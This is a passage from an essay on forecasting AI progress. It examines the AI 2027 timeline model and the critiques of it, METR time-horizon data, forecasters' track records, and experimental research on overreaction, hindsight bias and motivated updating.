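Lifland replied on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo, and they paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They dropped one argument for the accelerating curve after titotal showed that it counted against the curve. They also agreed that a graph they had shared, which showed METR's data along a steep curve, did not represent their forecasting model's typical output. Members of the team had plotted new AI models on that graph and called the agreement weak evidence for their forecast. But the curve didn't come from the forecasting model, so comparing new AI models with it didn't test the forecasting model.

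They defended the rest. Lifland wrote that it made no sense to use a RE-Bench ceiling of about 0.5 when the reference solutions already scored 1.0. The argument for acceleration was strongest at long horizons, since going from 100 to 1,000 years is probably much easier than going from one day to ten. Lifland had already revised the model so that acceleration could start later and vary in strength. The medians moved to 2029 and 2030, but the revised model still gave a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

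Neither side thought the past data could settle the matter. titotal drew six curves based on METR's measurements, with dates for a superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never, and endorsed none of them. Lifland agreed that much of the model had no empirical check, but thought a forecaster who wants to include every important factor has to estimate some by judgement. titotal concluded instead that people should make plans that work under extreme uncertainty and shouldn't base life decisions on such a model.

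The philosopher John Worrall argues that when scientists use data to set an adjustable number in a theory, the data support the finished version only if something else supports the theory's core. METR's data were a good reason to choose a doubling time of 4.5 months if you already expected a curve of that shape, but they gave little support to the shape itself.

The main risk was that the authors could adjust the model until it gave dates they already believed. Overfitting in the usual sense was less of a problem, because an overfitted curve would have matched the past better than these did. When a reader complained about such adjustments, Lifland answered that he had tried not to make them but "probably implicitly did to some extent". He added that Kokotajlo had moved to a later date, 2028, in significant part because of the model, which is some evidence that they didn't simply choose the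 answer. With so many adjustable numbers, readers had good reason to wait for results that the authors hadn't seen.

### How fast events followed the scenario

Those results arrived over the next 16 months. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, with most of the qualitative predictions on schedule. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%.

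These percentages don't mean that the forecast failed by 10–35%, because Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) expected events to fall behind the story in *AI 2027* more often than not. They wrote about 2027 because it was their single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. The story has a superhuman coder in March 2027, about 23 months after publication. At a constant 65% of that pace, it would arrive around March 2028, and at 70–90%, between June 2027 and January 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues likewise said in April that a 65% pace meant coding automation in 2028.

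A wrong starting point can distort such grades. The authors wrote the scenario before METR published its study showing that AI tools could slow programmers down, and they overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. The AI Futures Project told a reader that the speed-up in late 2025 was only about as large as they had thought it was at the start of the year. A grader who compares that with the scenario's starting figure will see no progress, although there had been a lot. The authors also grade themselves, and people who have made a prediction have a motive to read the data generously. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues on similar grounds that accommodation can sometimes be better than prediction, because nobody had a reason to tamper with the data.

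The scenario's overall pace is weak evidence about the disputed curve. The table therefore extends three curves from a 15-minute horizon in April 2025 and compares them with the best 80% horizons METR had measured a year later. The curves leave out the model's further adjustment for AI speeding up research.

| 80% time horizon | April 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 trend, doubling every 7 months | 49 minutes | 54 minutes |
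| Doubling every 4.5 months | 95 minutes | 111 minutes |
| First doubling in 4.5 months, each later one 10% faster | 115 minutes | 141 minutes |
| Best measured | 90 minutes | 186 minutes |

In April the constant 4.5-month doubling time looked about right, and in May the new model Claude Mythos Preview was above all three curves. Adjusting the May figure for METR's change of tasks in January brings it down to about two hours, between the two faster curves. The authors therefore deserve credit for expecting faster growth than METR's long-run trend. The data still can't show whether each doubling takes less time than the last, as they predicted, and that prediction mattered far more for their dates.

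### What one correct forecast is worth

Most readers can't check a model's code, so they rely on the forecaster's record. Only written forecasts are much use for this, because people's memories of having predicted something are unreliable. As in the Olympiad bet, readers multiply their trust in each forecaster by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened.

Suppose you trust two forecasters equally, and one gives an event a 70% chance and the other 60%. If the event happens, the first gains by 0.7 / 0.6, or 0.22 bits. If it doesn't, the first loses by 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.42 bits. When 70% is the correct probability, the first forecaster's average gain is

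0.7 × 0.22 − 0.3 × 0.42 = 0.03 bits

You would need about 32 independent questions like this, on average, to trust the better forecaster twice as much. A large disagreement provides more evidence, but forecasters seldom disagree that much about the near future.

Forecasting records are also subject to a selection effect. If a thousand people each guess the answers to ten even-odds questions, about one of them will get all ten right by luck. People hear about that person afterwards, much as they hear about whoever predicted the latest jump in AI. To judge a forecaster's record, you need to know how many other people were making forecasts.

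### Who underestimated AI

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and you would have done well to assume that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

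Todd includes predictions he got wrong. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027, and called that estimate "woefully off" after OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for such a result was about 2054. Todd did better on METR's 80% horizon, predicting six hours by the end of 2026 when most forecasters expected about three.

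Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often chose figures halfway between the old trend and the new one, which then continued. One mistake about the trend can therefore cause many misses, and a forecaster who happened to bet on the faster trend would have been right on most of the questions.

How accurate forecasters appear also depends on the questions they were asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a survey in which people forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was also fairly close on two other benchmarks, but it was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores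 and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. Todd's "almost everyone" therefore seems too strong for 2025, though it fits the mathematical results of 2026 well.

### The 2022 tournament

The 2022 forecasting tournament allows a fairer comparison, because everyone made their predictions in advance and the questions covered more than AI. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the predictions on those questions.

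On four AI questions, the domain experts gave higher probabilities to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the ratios gives about 65 to 1, or six bits, in favour of the experts. That would be right only if the four results were independent. All four depended on language models improving faster than people expected, so the real figure is probably closer to two or three bits, and it applies to questions about AI benchmarks.

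Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. For example, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the median expert expected 0.60 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

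The institute then checked whether participants' accuracy correlated with their beliefs about long-term risks, including the risk from AI, and found correlations close to zero in every case. This is weak evidence that accuracy and long-run beliefs are unrelated, because 38 questions can't separate forecasters of similar skill very well. But the tournament can't be cited as evidence that the best short-run forecasters are more worried about AI, or less worried, than the rest.

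### From next year's scores to distant dates

In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for an advanced AI that could pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests, as Hadshar reports. The experts' median was 2046. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives newer figures from a different panel, surveyed that April and May. It defines AGI as AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

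You can't subtract one survey's results from the other's, because the milestones and most of the respondents differ. A better measure of change is a question about AI's effect on society by 2040, which 264 of the panel's experts and superforecasters answered in both 2025 and 2026. On a ten-point scale, the experts' average forecast rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Most individual forecasts changed by less than a point.

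The 2050 figure is also conditional on AGI arriving this century, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50 / 80, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecasts were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional median is in the late 2050s.

The same experts expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. That should lower your trust in their time horizon forecasts. How much it should lower your trust in their 2050 forecast depends on how much the two forecasts have in common. Suppose you trust two forecasters equally, and one gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance and the other 10%, so your estimate is 35%. The first then does so well on near-term questions that you trust them four times as much as the second on those questions.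 If the extra trust applies fully to AGI forecasts, your estimate should rise to 50%. If you think there is only a one in four chance that it applies, and that otherwise the near-term record is irrelevant to AGI, your estimate should rise to 39%.

A forecaster's accuracy on one kind of question may not fully carry over to another. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-run questions, mostly about geopolitics, and did worse than experts on AI benchmarks only three years ahead. A good record on resolved AI questions should count for more when the forecast is for a near date. For example, a forecast of coding automation by 2028 depends largely on trends that those questions measured. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, but still put AGI two decades later. The experts' reasons for that gap concern obstacles that none of the resolved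 questions has tested.

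## Overreaction, slow updating and hindsight

A forecaster's record shows how good their probabilities have been, but not how well they respond to each new result. Economists and psychologists have tested this separately, mostly with questions whose answers mattered little to the participants. Nearly everyone updated in the right direction, but often too much or too little.

### Too much from weak evidence, too little from strong

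Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, recruited 500 people online for a game with two decks of cards. In one round, the green deck might be 60% spades and the purple deck 60% diamonds. A computer picked a deck at random and dealt one card from it, and the participant estimated the chance that it came from each deck. Here, a spade makes the green deck 60% likely. Better answers raised the chance of winning a $100 bonus. The researchers tested 16 strengths of evidence, from a likelihood ratio of 1.02 (nearly identical decks) to 20 (each deck almost all one suit).

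Participants treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. If S is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, their answers roughly fit the curve

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

The table shows where this curve takes someone who starts at even odds.

| Likelihood ratio | Correct credence | Credence on the fitted curve |
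|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 50.5% | 51.1% |
| 1.11 | 52.6% | 53.9% |
| 1.8 | 64% | 64% |
| 5 | 83% | 78% |
| 20 | 95% | 88% |

People switch from overreacting to underreacting at a ratio of about 1.8, a little under one bit. Most earlier experiments of this kind found that people update too little, but they rarely used a ratio below 1.5, so they missed the overreaction.

The researchers think this happens because people usually know whether news should raise or lower their estimate but have only a rough idea of how strong the news is. They tend towards a middling update, which is too large for weak news and too small for strong news. People who had practised more made smaller errors, as did those who did better on a short reasoning test. In a third experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning before and after a shot. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which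 barely matter, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth.

Expected results are usually weak evidence. If you give a view a 50% chance of being true, a result you were 90% sure of seeing can raise that to at most 55.6%, a likelihood ratio of 1.25. On the fitted curve, it would rise to 57%, slightly above that maximum. One such error is harmless, but AI forecasters see new results every week. Ten independent results with a likelihood ratio of 1.11 each should take you from 50% to 74%. If you overreacted to each one as the card players did, you would reach 83%.

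Forecasters may not always overreact to expected results. People may not notice very weak evidence, and they tend to update too little when they are unsure which way the evidence points, as Cotra's readers were with the Chinchilla study. The card players also updated less on three cards shown together than on a single card as strong as the three combined. Forecasters may therefore update too much if they react to each benchmark as it comes out, and too little if they review the whole year in December.

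Whether people overreact or underreact can also depend on the type of question. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people given the same information underreacted when they inferred the underlying state and overreacted when they revised their forecasts. A timeline forecaster does both, first judging which view of AI is right and then revising the dates. If the same gap appears there, a forecaster could move their dates too far while hardly changing their mind about which view is right.

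People also seek out too much weak evidence. In a working-paper version, Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy cards before guessing. Most bought at least one card when the decks were so similar that a card was worth less than its price. But when the cards were informative enough to justify buying three, 81% bought fewer.

### Movement and uncertainty

In the card game the researchers knew the right answer, which nobody does for AI timelines. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a way to test forecasts without it. If your credence in a statement goes from p to q, they define

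movement = (q − p)²

uncertainty at p = p(1 − p)

Movement over several updates is the sum of the squared changes in your probability. Uncertainty is greatest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and is zero at 0% and 100%. The theorem is that a Bayesian's expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in their uncertainty, so if you keep changing your mind, your uncertainty should on average be falling.

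The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single update,

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − q)

By conservation of expected evidence, the average of q is p, so the right-hand side averages zero.

You can check this with two tosses of a fair coin and the statement "both will be heads", which has a 25% probability before the first toss. The initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875.

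| Tosses | Credence | Movement in step 1 | Movement in step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The average total is 0.1875, equal to the initial uncertainty, which falls to zero by the end. The equality also holds for each step. After the first toss, uncertainty is 0.25 half the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.125, a fall of 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, uncertainty rises before it falls, so a single run can break the equality even if the forecaster makes no mistake.

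Suppose someone's estimate swings between 40% and 60%. Each swing adds 0.04 to their movement and leaves their uncertainty at 0.24. After six swings, their total movement equals what a Bayesian starting at 40% should expect before learning the answer. This alone doesn't show that they overreact, because even a perfect forecaster sometimes gets a run of contradictory news. A Bayesian starting from 50%, though, has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07, which would take more than 50 swings of that size. Small movement on a single question can't show that someone updates too slowly, because good updating can also produce very little movement.

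Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. For careless reporting to explain the excess, it would have had to add random errors of about 13 percentage points around a credence of 50%. People who moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second half. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only 5% too much, and 1% too much once the researchers removed very small trades.

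Forecasters can move too much because they overreact to news or because they give too little weight to what they believed before, and the test doesn't distinguish between these causes. It can also miss a forecaster who always drifts towards the same answer, since it mainly detects a tendency to return towards 50%.

The card experiment suggests that the size of the error should depend on how far away the event is, because news about a distant event is usually weak. Augenblick and colleagues found this pattern in sports betting and in options on the S&P 500 share index. Option prices moved too much when expiry was months away, and by the right amount or too little in the last two weeks. Forecasts of AI in the 2030s have much longer to run than those options, so overreaction seems the more likely error.

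### Does Metaculus update too slowly?

Scott Alexander made the opposite complaint about Metaculus, that its forecasts moved too slowly. He suggested that old forecasts might be staying in the average. If early users say 80% and newcomers who have seen the latest news say 10%, the average falls for days as more newcomers join.

*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested for slow updating on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, using the site's public median forecast. It measured the autocorrelation of daily changes, which is positive if a rise one day tends to be followed by another the next. Overall, the autocorrelation was negative, meaning that a rise tended to be followed by a fall. The likely reason is noise on questions with few forecasters, where one odd forecast moves the median and the next few move it back.

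The author estimated by eye that the one-day autocorrelation was about 0.1 on the questions with the most forecasts, so a five-point rise today predicts a further rise of about half a point tomorrow. There was no effect over two days. The author had to "torture the data" to find any momentum and had little confidence that the result applied to any particular question.

This is fairly good evidence against a large day-to-day lag on popular questions. It is much weaker evidence against people taking six months to accept that a trend has changed, because a delay that long would barely show up from one day to the next. Autocorrelation is also a weak test. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who gave new evidence 85% of its proper weight, with 100 sequences of forecasts in each sample. Their own test detected the error in 63% of samples, while a one-step autocorrelation test detected it in 14%.

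### What a test of timeline forecasts would need

Neither Augenblick and Rabin nor the Metaculus analysis reports a result for AI timelines. Because the theorem holds over any period, researchers could apply the movement test to these timelines before anyone builds the AI in question, though they would need the right kind of data.

For this test, forecasters would have to repeatedly give probabilities for a fixed statement, such as "the Automated Coder will arrive before 2030", without changing the definition. Most published revisions are new medians, which the theorem doesn't cover. Expected dates alone aren't enough either. A forecaster whose expected date moves back and forth between 2030 and 2040 may still be updating rationally, because each move could be balanced by a small chance of a far larger one the other way. The test does work if the forecaster also reports the variance of the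 distribution each time, with the fall in variance replacing the fall in uncertainty.

Augenblick and Rabin also recommend using the test only when total movement across all the data is at least 3. Greenblatt revised the probability of full automation by the start of 2029 down ten points and then up about eleven, which adds up to a movement of only 0.022, and uncertainty rose slightly. It would take about 136 histories like this to reach 3, and they couldn't all come from people reacting to the same models, since their errors would be related. So the test gives no evidence that Greenblatt's reversal was bad updating, and a useful study would need many forecasters, many different milestones and several years of records.

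### Hindsight bias

Forecasters can also go wrong after the result, when they try to remember what they expected. Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on this error. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas that began in 1814. For some students, the passage ended with a sentence stating which of four possible outcomes had occurred, and for most of them that sentence was false. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome.

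One group, which wasn't told the outcome, gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Students who had read that the British won gave it 57%, although everyone was instructed to judge from the passage. Across 24 such comparisons, the group told an outcome always gave it a higher probability than the group that wasn't, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and its odds roughly doubled.

Some increase might be reasonable, because people can learn something about events of that kind from an outcome. The second experiment ruled out this explanation by asking students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. They still gave it a probability 9.2 points higher than students who didn't know it. In the third, students who knew the outcome guessed the answers of students who didn't, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. People may therefore also overestimate how many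 others expected a result.

Fischhoff also describes a study of how people remember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated the probability of events such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed had not. Many events they had called very unlikely did happen, but they remembered almost none of these as surprises.

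FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 work and two failures. In the successful attempt, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen, Kwan and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderate effect of 0.6 standard deviations. The failures, from 2024 and 2025, are a reason to distrust the exact size of Fischhoff's figures. The existence of hindsight bias is less in doubt, because other researchers have found it in settings as different as medical diagnosis and labour disputes.

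### "I already expected that"

Hindsight bias makes people update too little on results that should have surprised them. Suppose you have 80% credence in slow AI progress and 20% in fast progress. You then see a result that had a 10% chance under the slow view and a 50% chance under the fast one. The result was five times as likely under the fast view, so your credence in fast progress should rise to 56%.

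But you wrote nothing down, and hindsight adds ten points to both probabilities. You now believe that the slow view gave the result 20% and the fast view 60%. The ratio has dropped to 3, so your credence in fast progress rises only to 43%. You still think slow progress is more likely, when you should have changed your mind. If you decide that both views predicted the result equally well, you won't update at all. Fischhoff warned that people who underestimate past surprises put their beliefs through very weak tests and so find little reason to change them.

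If you say "I already expected that", you can therefore be making either of two opposite errors. You are likely to update too much if you really did expect the result, and you will update too little if you only think you did. You can't tell from memory which error you are making, because learning the result has changed what you remember expecting.

Writing the forecast down beforehand solves this. In the example, you would have recorded an overall probability of 18% for the result, made up of 50% under fast progress and 10% under the other view. You would also have recorded that your belief in fast progress should become 56% if the result happened and 12% if it didn't. When the news comes, you look up the answer. The written forecast also protects you from overreacting to a result you gave 90%, because it shows how little that result should change your view.

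People most often leave out the probabilities under each view. If you had recorded only the 18%, you would know that the result had surprised you, but you would have to reconstruct from memory which view it favoured. A bet is similarly incomplete. Cole Wyeth's bet on the Olympiad gold, at around 20%, shows only that Wyeth thought a gold was more likely than that.

Nobody can forecast every result, and some of the most important ones will concern questions nobody thought to ask. But when you learn that a report exists, you can still write down a guess before opening it. If you have already seen the result, you could describe the test to a colleague who hasn't and ask what they would have predicted. This won't recover the forecast you would have made, but it will give you one that the result hasn't influenced.

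## Motivated updating

Motivated updating means changing a belief by more or less than the evidence warrants because of what you want to be true. Someone who overreacts to weak evidence whichever way it points is making an honest error, but the error is motivated if its size or direction depends on whether the news is welcome. A colleague who hasn't seen a result can help you work out what you would have predicted, but not if you both want the same thing to be true.

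Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, describes this as an extra term in Bayes' rule:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + φ × motive

The motive term is positive for a conclusion you want to reach and negative for one you don't. φ measures how easily your wishes sway you, and is zero for a Bayesian. A motivated person therefore behaves as if they had received one more piece of evidence. You can't detect this extra term by comparing two people's beliefs, because they may have started with different priors or read different news.

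### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment on motivated updating. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford students and selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. They saw each study's result first, then its method and some criticisms of it. On scales from −8 to 8, they rated each study and reported how far their own views had moved.

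Supporters of capital punishment rated the study that found a deterrent effect as better conducted than the other study, by 3.1 points, while opponents rated it as worse, by 1.8 points. The table shows the average change students reported in their support for capital punishment, using figures reprinted in Guess and Coppock (2020).

| What the students had read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
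| Result only: it deters | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Result only: it does not deter | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Details and criticism of the study finding deterrence | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Details and criticism of the study finding none | +0.7 | −0.8 |

Both groups shifted their views toward the evidence when they had seen only the results. Their views diverged once they had details they could dispute, and each group then took both studies as support for its own side.

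The unequal ratings don't prove motivated reasoning. Suppose you are 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder. You think a study has a 50% chance of being sound, that a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and that an unsound one is right half the time. If a study finds no deterrence, the chance that it is sound falls to 26%. If it finds deterrence, the chance rises to 62%. You are right to rate the study that finds deterrence more highly, since a surprising result is more likely to come from an unsound study. But the study that finds no deterrence should still lower your belief from 90% to 79%, and the one that finds deterrence should then bring it back to 90%. The students said they ended up more extreme than they began, which this reasoning doesn't justify.

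Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment online with 118 people and got the same pattern. They still reject the original conclusion, because everyone in the 1979 study read the same mixture of evidence and there was no control group. When they randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. Measurement also matters, since researchers who compared attitudes before and after, instead of asking people how far they had moved, have not found that the groups polarised. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, conclude that genuine polarisation happens but is infrequent.

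### How honest people can move apart

Two people with different background beliefs can update in opposite directions on the same evidence without either being biased. Suppose an AI company announces that AI has greatly sped up its research. An open company would make this announcement 90% of the time if the speed-up was real and 10% if it wasn't. A secretive company hides real breakthroughs and boasts when it needs investors, so it would make the announcement 30% of the time if the speed-up was real and 90% if it wasn't.

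Ana and Ben accept all four of these figures, and both start at 50% on whether the speed-up is real. Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that the company is open, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. For Ana, the likelihood ratio is

(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.78 / 0.26 = 3

so Ana's credence rises to 75%. For Ben the ratio is 0.42 / 0.74, or 0.57, and Ben's credence falls to 36%. The announcement has moved them 39 points apart, and both have followed Bayes' rule.

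You could test whether Ben is being honest by asking what Ben would have concluded if the company had stayed silent. By Ben's own figures, silence should have raised Ben's credence to 69%. If Ben would also have taken silence as a sign that nothing was happening, the theory about secretive companies is an excuse.

### News about your abilities, your money and your party

Thaler's experiment removes this problem by giving people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions, for example on crime under President Obama, with a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A computer then told them that the true answer was above or below their number, and they had to judge whether the message came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong.

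Participants had said that "above" and "below" were equally likely, so neither message was evidence about its source. Yet they thought messages that suited their political party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than messages that went against it. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics and larger for stronger partisans. It appeared again a year later with new participants. Trust in messages on neutral topics fell between the two. On the political topics, participants also trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true messages that corrected them.

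If we assume that trust in the two kinds of message was evenly spaced around 50%, the motive in Thaler's experiment had the same effect as about a quarter of a bit of evidence in each direction. That is small compared with strong evidence, but a result that was certain under your view and 90% likely under the rival view provides only 0.15 bits, so a motive that strong would outweigh it.

Studies of how people update on news about their own qualities have given less consistent results. Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people feedback on their intelligence and looks. Participants responded to good news roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but with bad news they took little account of the strength of the evidence and tended to avoid learning more. In a neutral comparison task, the direction of the news made no difference. Möbius and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Self-Confidence*,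 asked people to judge whether they had scored in the top half on an intelligence test. Participants gave too much weight to good news relative to bad, and also updated too little overall. Both errors were much smaller when some participants did the same task on behalf of a robot.

*Good news and bad news are still news* (Coutts, 2018) found the opposite pattern, with participants giving more weight to bad news than to good. The 326 participants judged four events, including their own result on a quiz and the roll of virtual dice, and received hints that were right two thirds of the time. They showed the same pattern with dice when they had nothing to gain from the outcome, so motive can't be the explanation. According to Barron (2018), in *Belief Updating*, Coutts attributes the pattern to the experiment's design, in which good outcomes were unlikely and most hints were therefore negative.

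Barron told participants the correct prior and offered some of them a large bonus if one of two possibilities turned out to be true. They showed no bias towards the profitable answer. On average they updated almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires, although individuals varied a lot. Pleasant news doesn't seem to be enough to bias people either. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2024), Thaler tested more than 1,500 people on subjects such as cancer survival and infant mortality. They trusted good news no more than bad, and the estimate of the difference was precise.

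Thaler's earlier paper lists eight experiments on good and bad news, and only three of them found that people favour good news. Thaler thinks many of these designs were too weak to detect a motive, because participants updated too little on everything. The evidence for motivated updating is therefore good when the motive is political loyalty, mixed when it is self-image, and weak when it is money or simple hope. Even biased people usually move in the direction of the evidence. None of the experiments involved forecasting AI, but a forecaster who has publicly defended a date, and whose friends agree with it, has something in common with both a partisan and a person awaiting a test score.

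### How motive changes the reading of an expected result

A new AI model produces dozens of scores and anecdotes, and a forecaster can choose which to discuss after seeing them all. Suppose five measures each have, independently, a 60% chance of favouring your view if it is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. A favourable result on one measure you picked in advance would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. But the chance that at least one of the five favours your view is 99% if you are right and 92% if you are wrong, a ratio of only 1.07. If you tell readers only that you found a measure in your favour, those who started at 50% should move to 52%, but they will move to 60% if they think you chose it beforehand.

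A forecaster can also bias an update by checking unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, even if every flaw they find is real. In two experiments, Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, search harder for ways to refute them, and judge them weaker as a result. For example, a forecaster might have twenty results worth half a bit each, ten for short timelines and ten for long ones, and a careful check would discredit three on each side. If they check only the ten they dislike, they are left with ten against seven. They will think they have 1.5 bits of evidence for their view, enough to move from 50% to 74%, when the evidence is balanced.

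People can also apply a double standard to successful predictions. After a year of steady progress, someone with short timelines may take credit for predicting that the trend would continue, but dismiss the other side's prediction that nothing dramatic would happen as trivial. Someone with long timelines may do the reverse. If you claim credit because your view gave such a year a higher probability than your rival's did, you should be willing to give your rival the same credit when their view gave the higher probability.

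All of these habits can make a forecaster say "this confirms my view" whatever happens. Take a forecaster with short timelines who is waiting for a new model:

| Outcome | Probability under short timelines | Probability under long timelines | Likelihood ratio | What the forecaster says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above trend | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | "This confirms my view. Progress is speeding up." |
| On trend | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | "This confirms my view. The trend is holding." |
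| Below trend | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | "This confirms my view. They are holding back their best model." |

The outcome can be good evidence for or against short timelines. But the forecaster was certain to say "this confirms my view" whether timelines were short (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1) or long, so the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1. Someone who heard only the statement would learn nothing about timelines from it.

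If the forecaster would have stayed quiet after a result below the trend, the statement has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. If they would have said it only after a result above the trend, the ratio is 4. So a forecaster's claims of success are stronger evidence if the forecaster sometimes admits failure. The sceptic of METR's trend who said what evidence would change their mind, and later wrote that they had been wrong, has earned some trust this way.

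### Reasons to want short timelines

Critics most often mention money as the motive. People who work at AI companies may own shares, and investors pay more for a company that seems close to transforming the economy. Anthropic is now a public company worth about a trillion dollars, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic's staff expect faster AI progress than the US public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults in August. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

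A financial motive could produce this gap, but so could several other things. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, but 59% of staff said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the US adults who use it at work. Some staff also presumably joined because they already expected rapid progress. The experiments by Coutts and Barron are a reason to doubt that money alone distorts beliefs much, but their participants stood to gain perhaps only $80 and faced no pressure to agree with colleagues. The staff may also be closer to the truth, since most forecasters have underestimated AI in recent years.

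Another suggested motive is the wish to be saved from death. According to the "Maes–Garreau law", people predict that a wonderful technology will arrive just before the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, checked this against 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between forecasters' ages and the number of years they predicted until AI. If people had been choosing dates within their own lifetimes, older forecasters would have predicted clearly shorter waits. This is fairly good evidence against that one motive, though AI Impacts points out that the law might still hold for technologies that would save lives more directly, such as uploading a mind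 to a computer.

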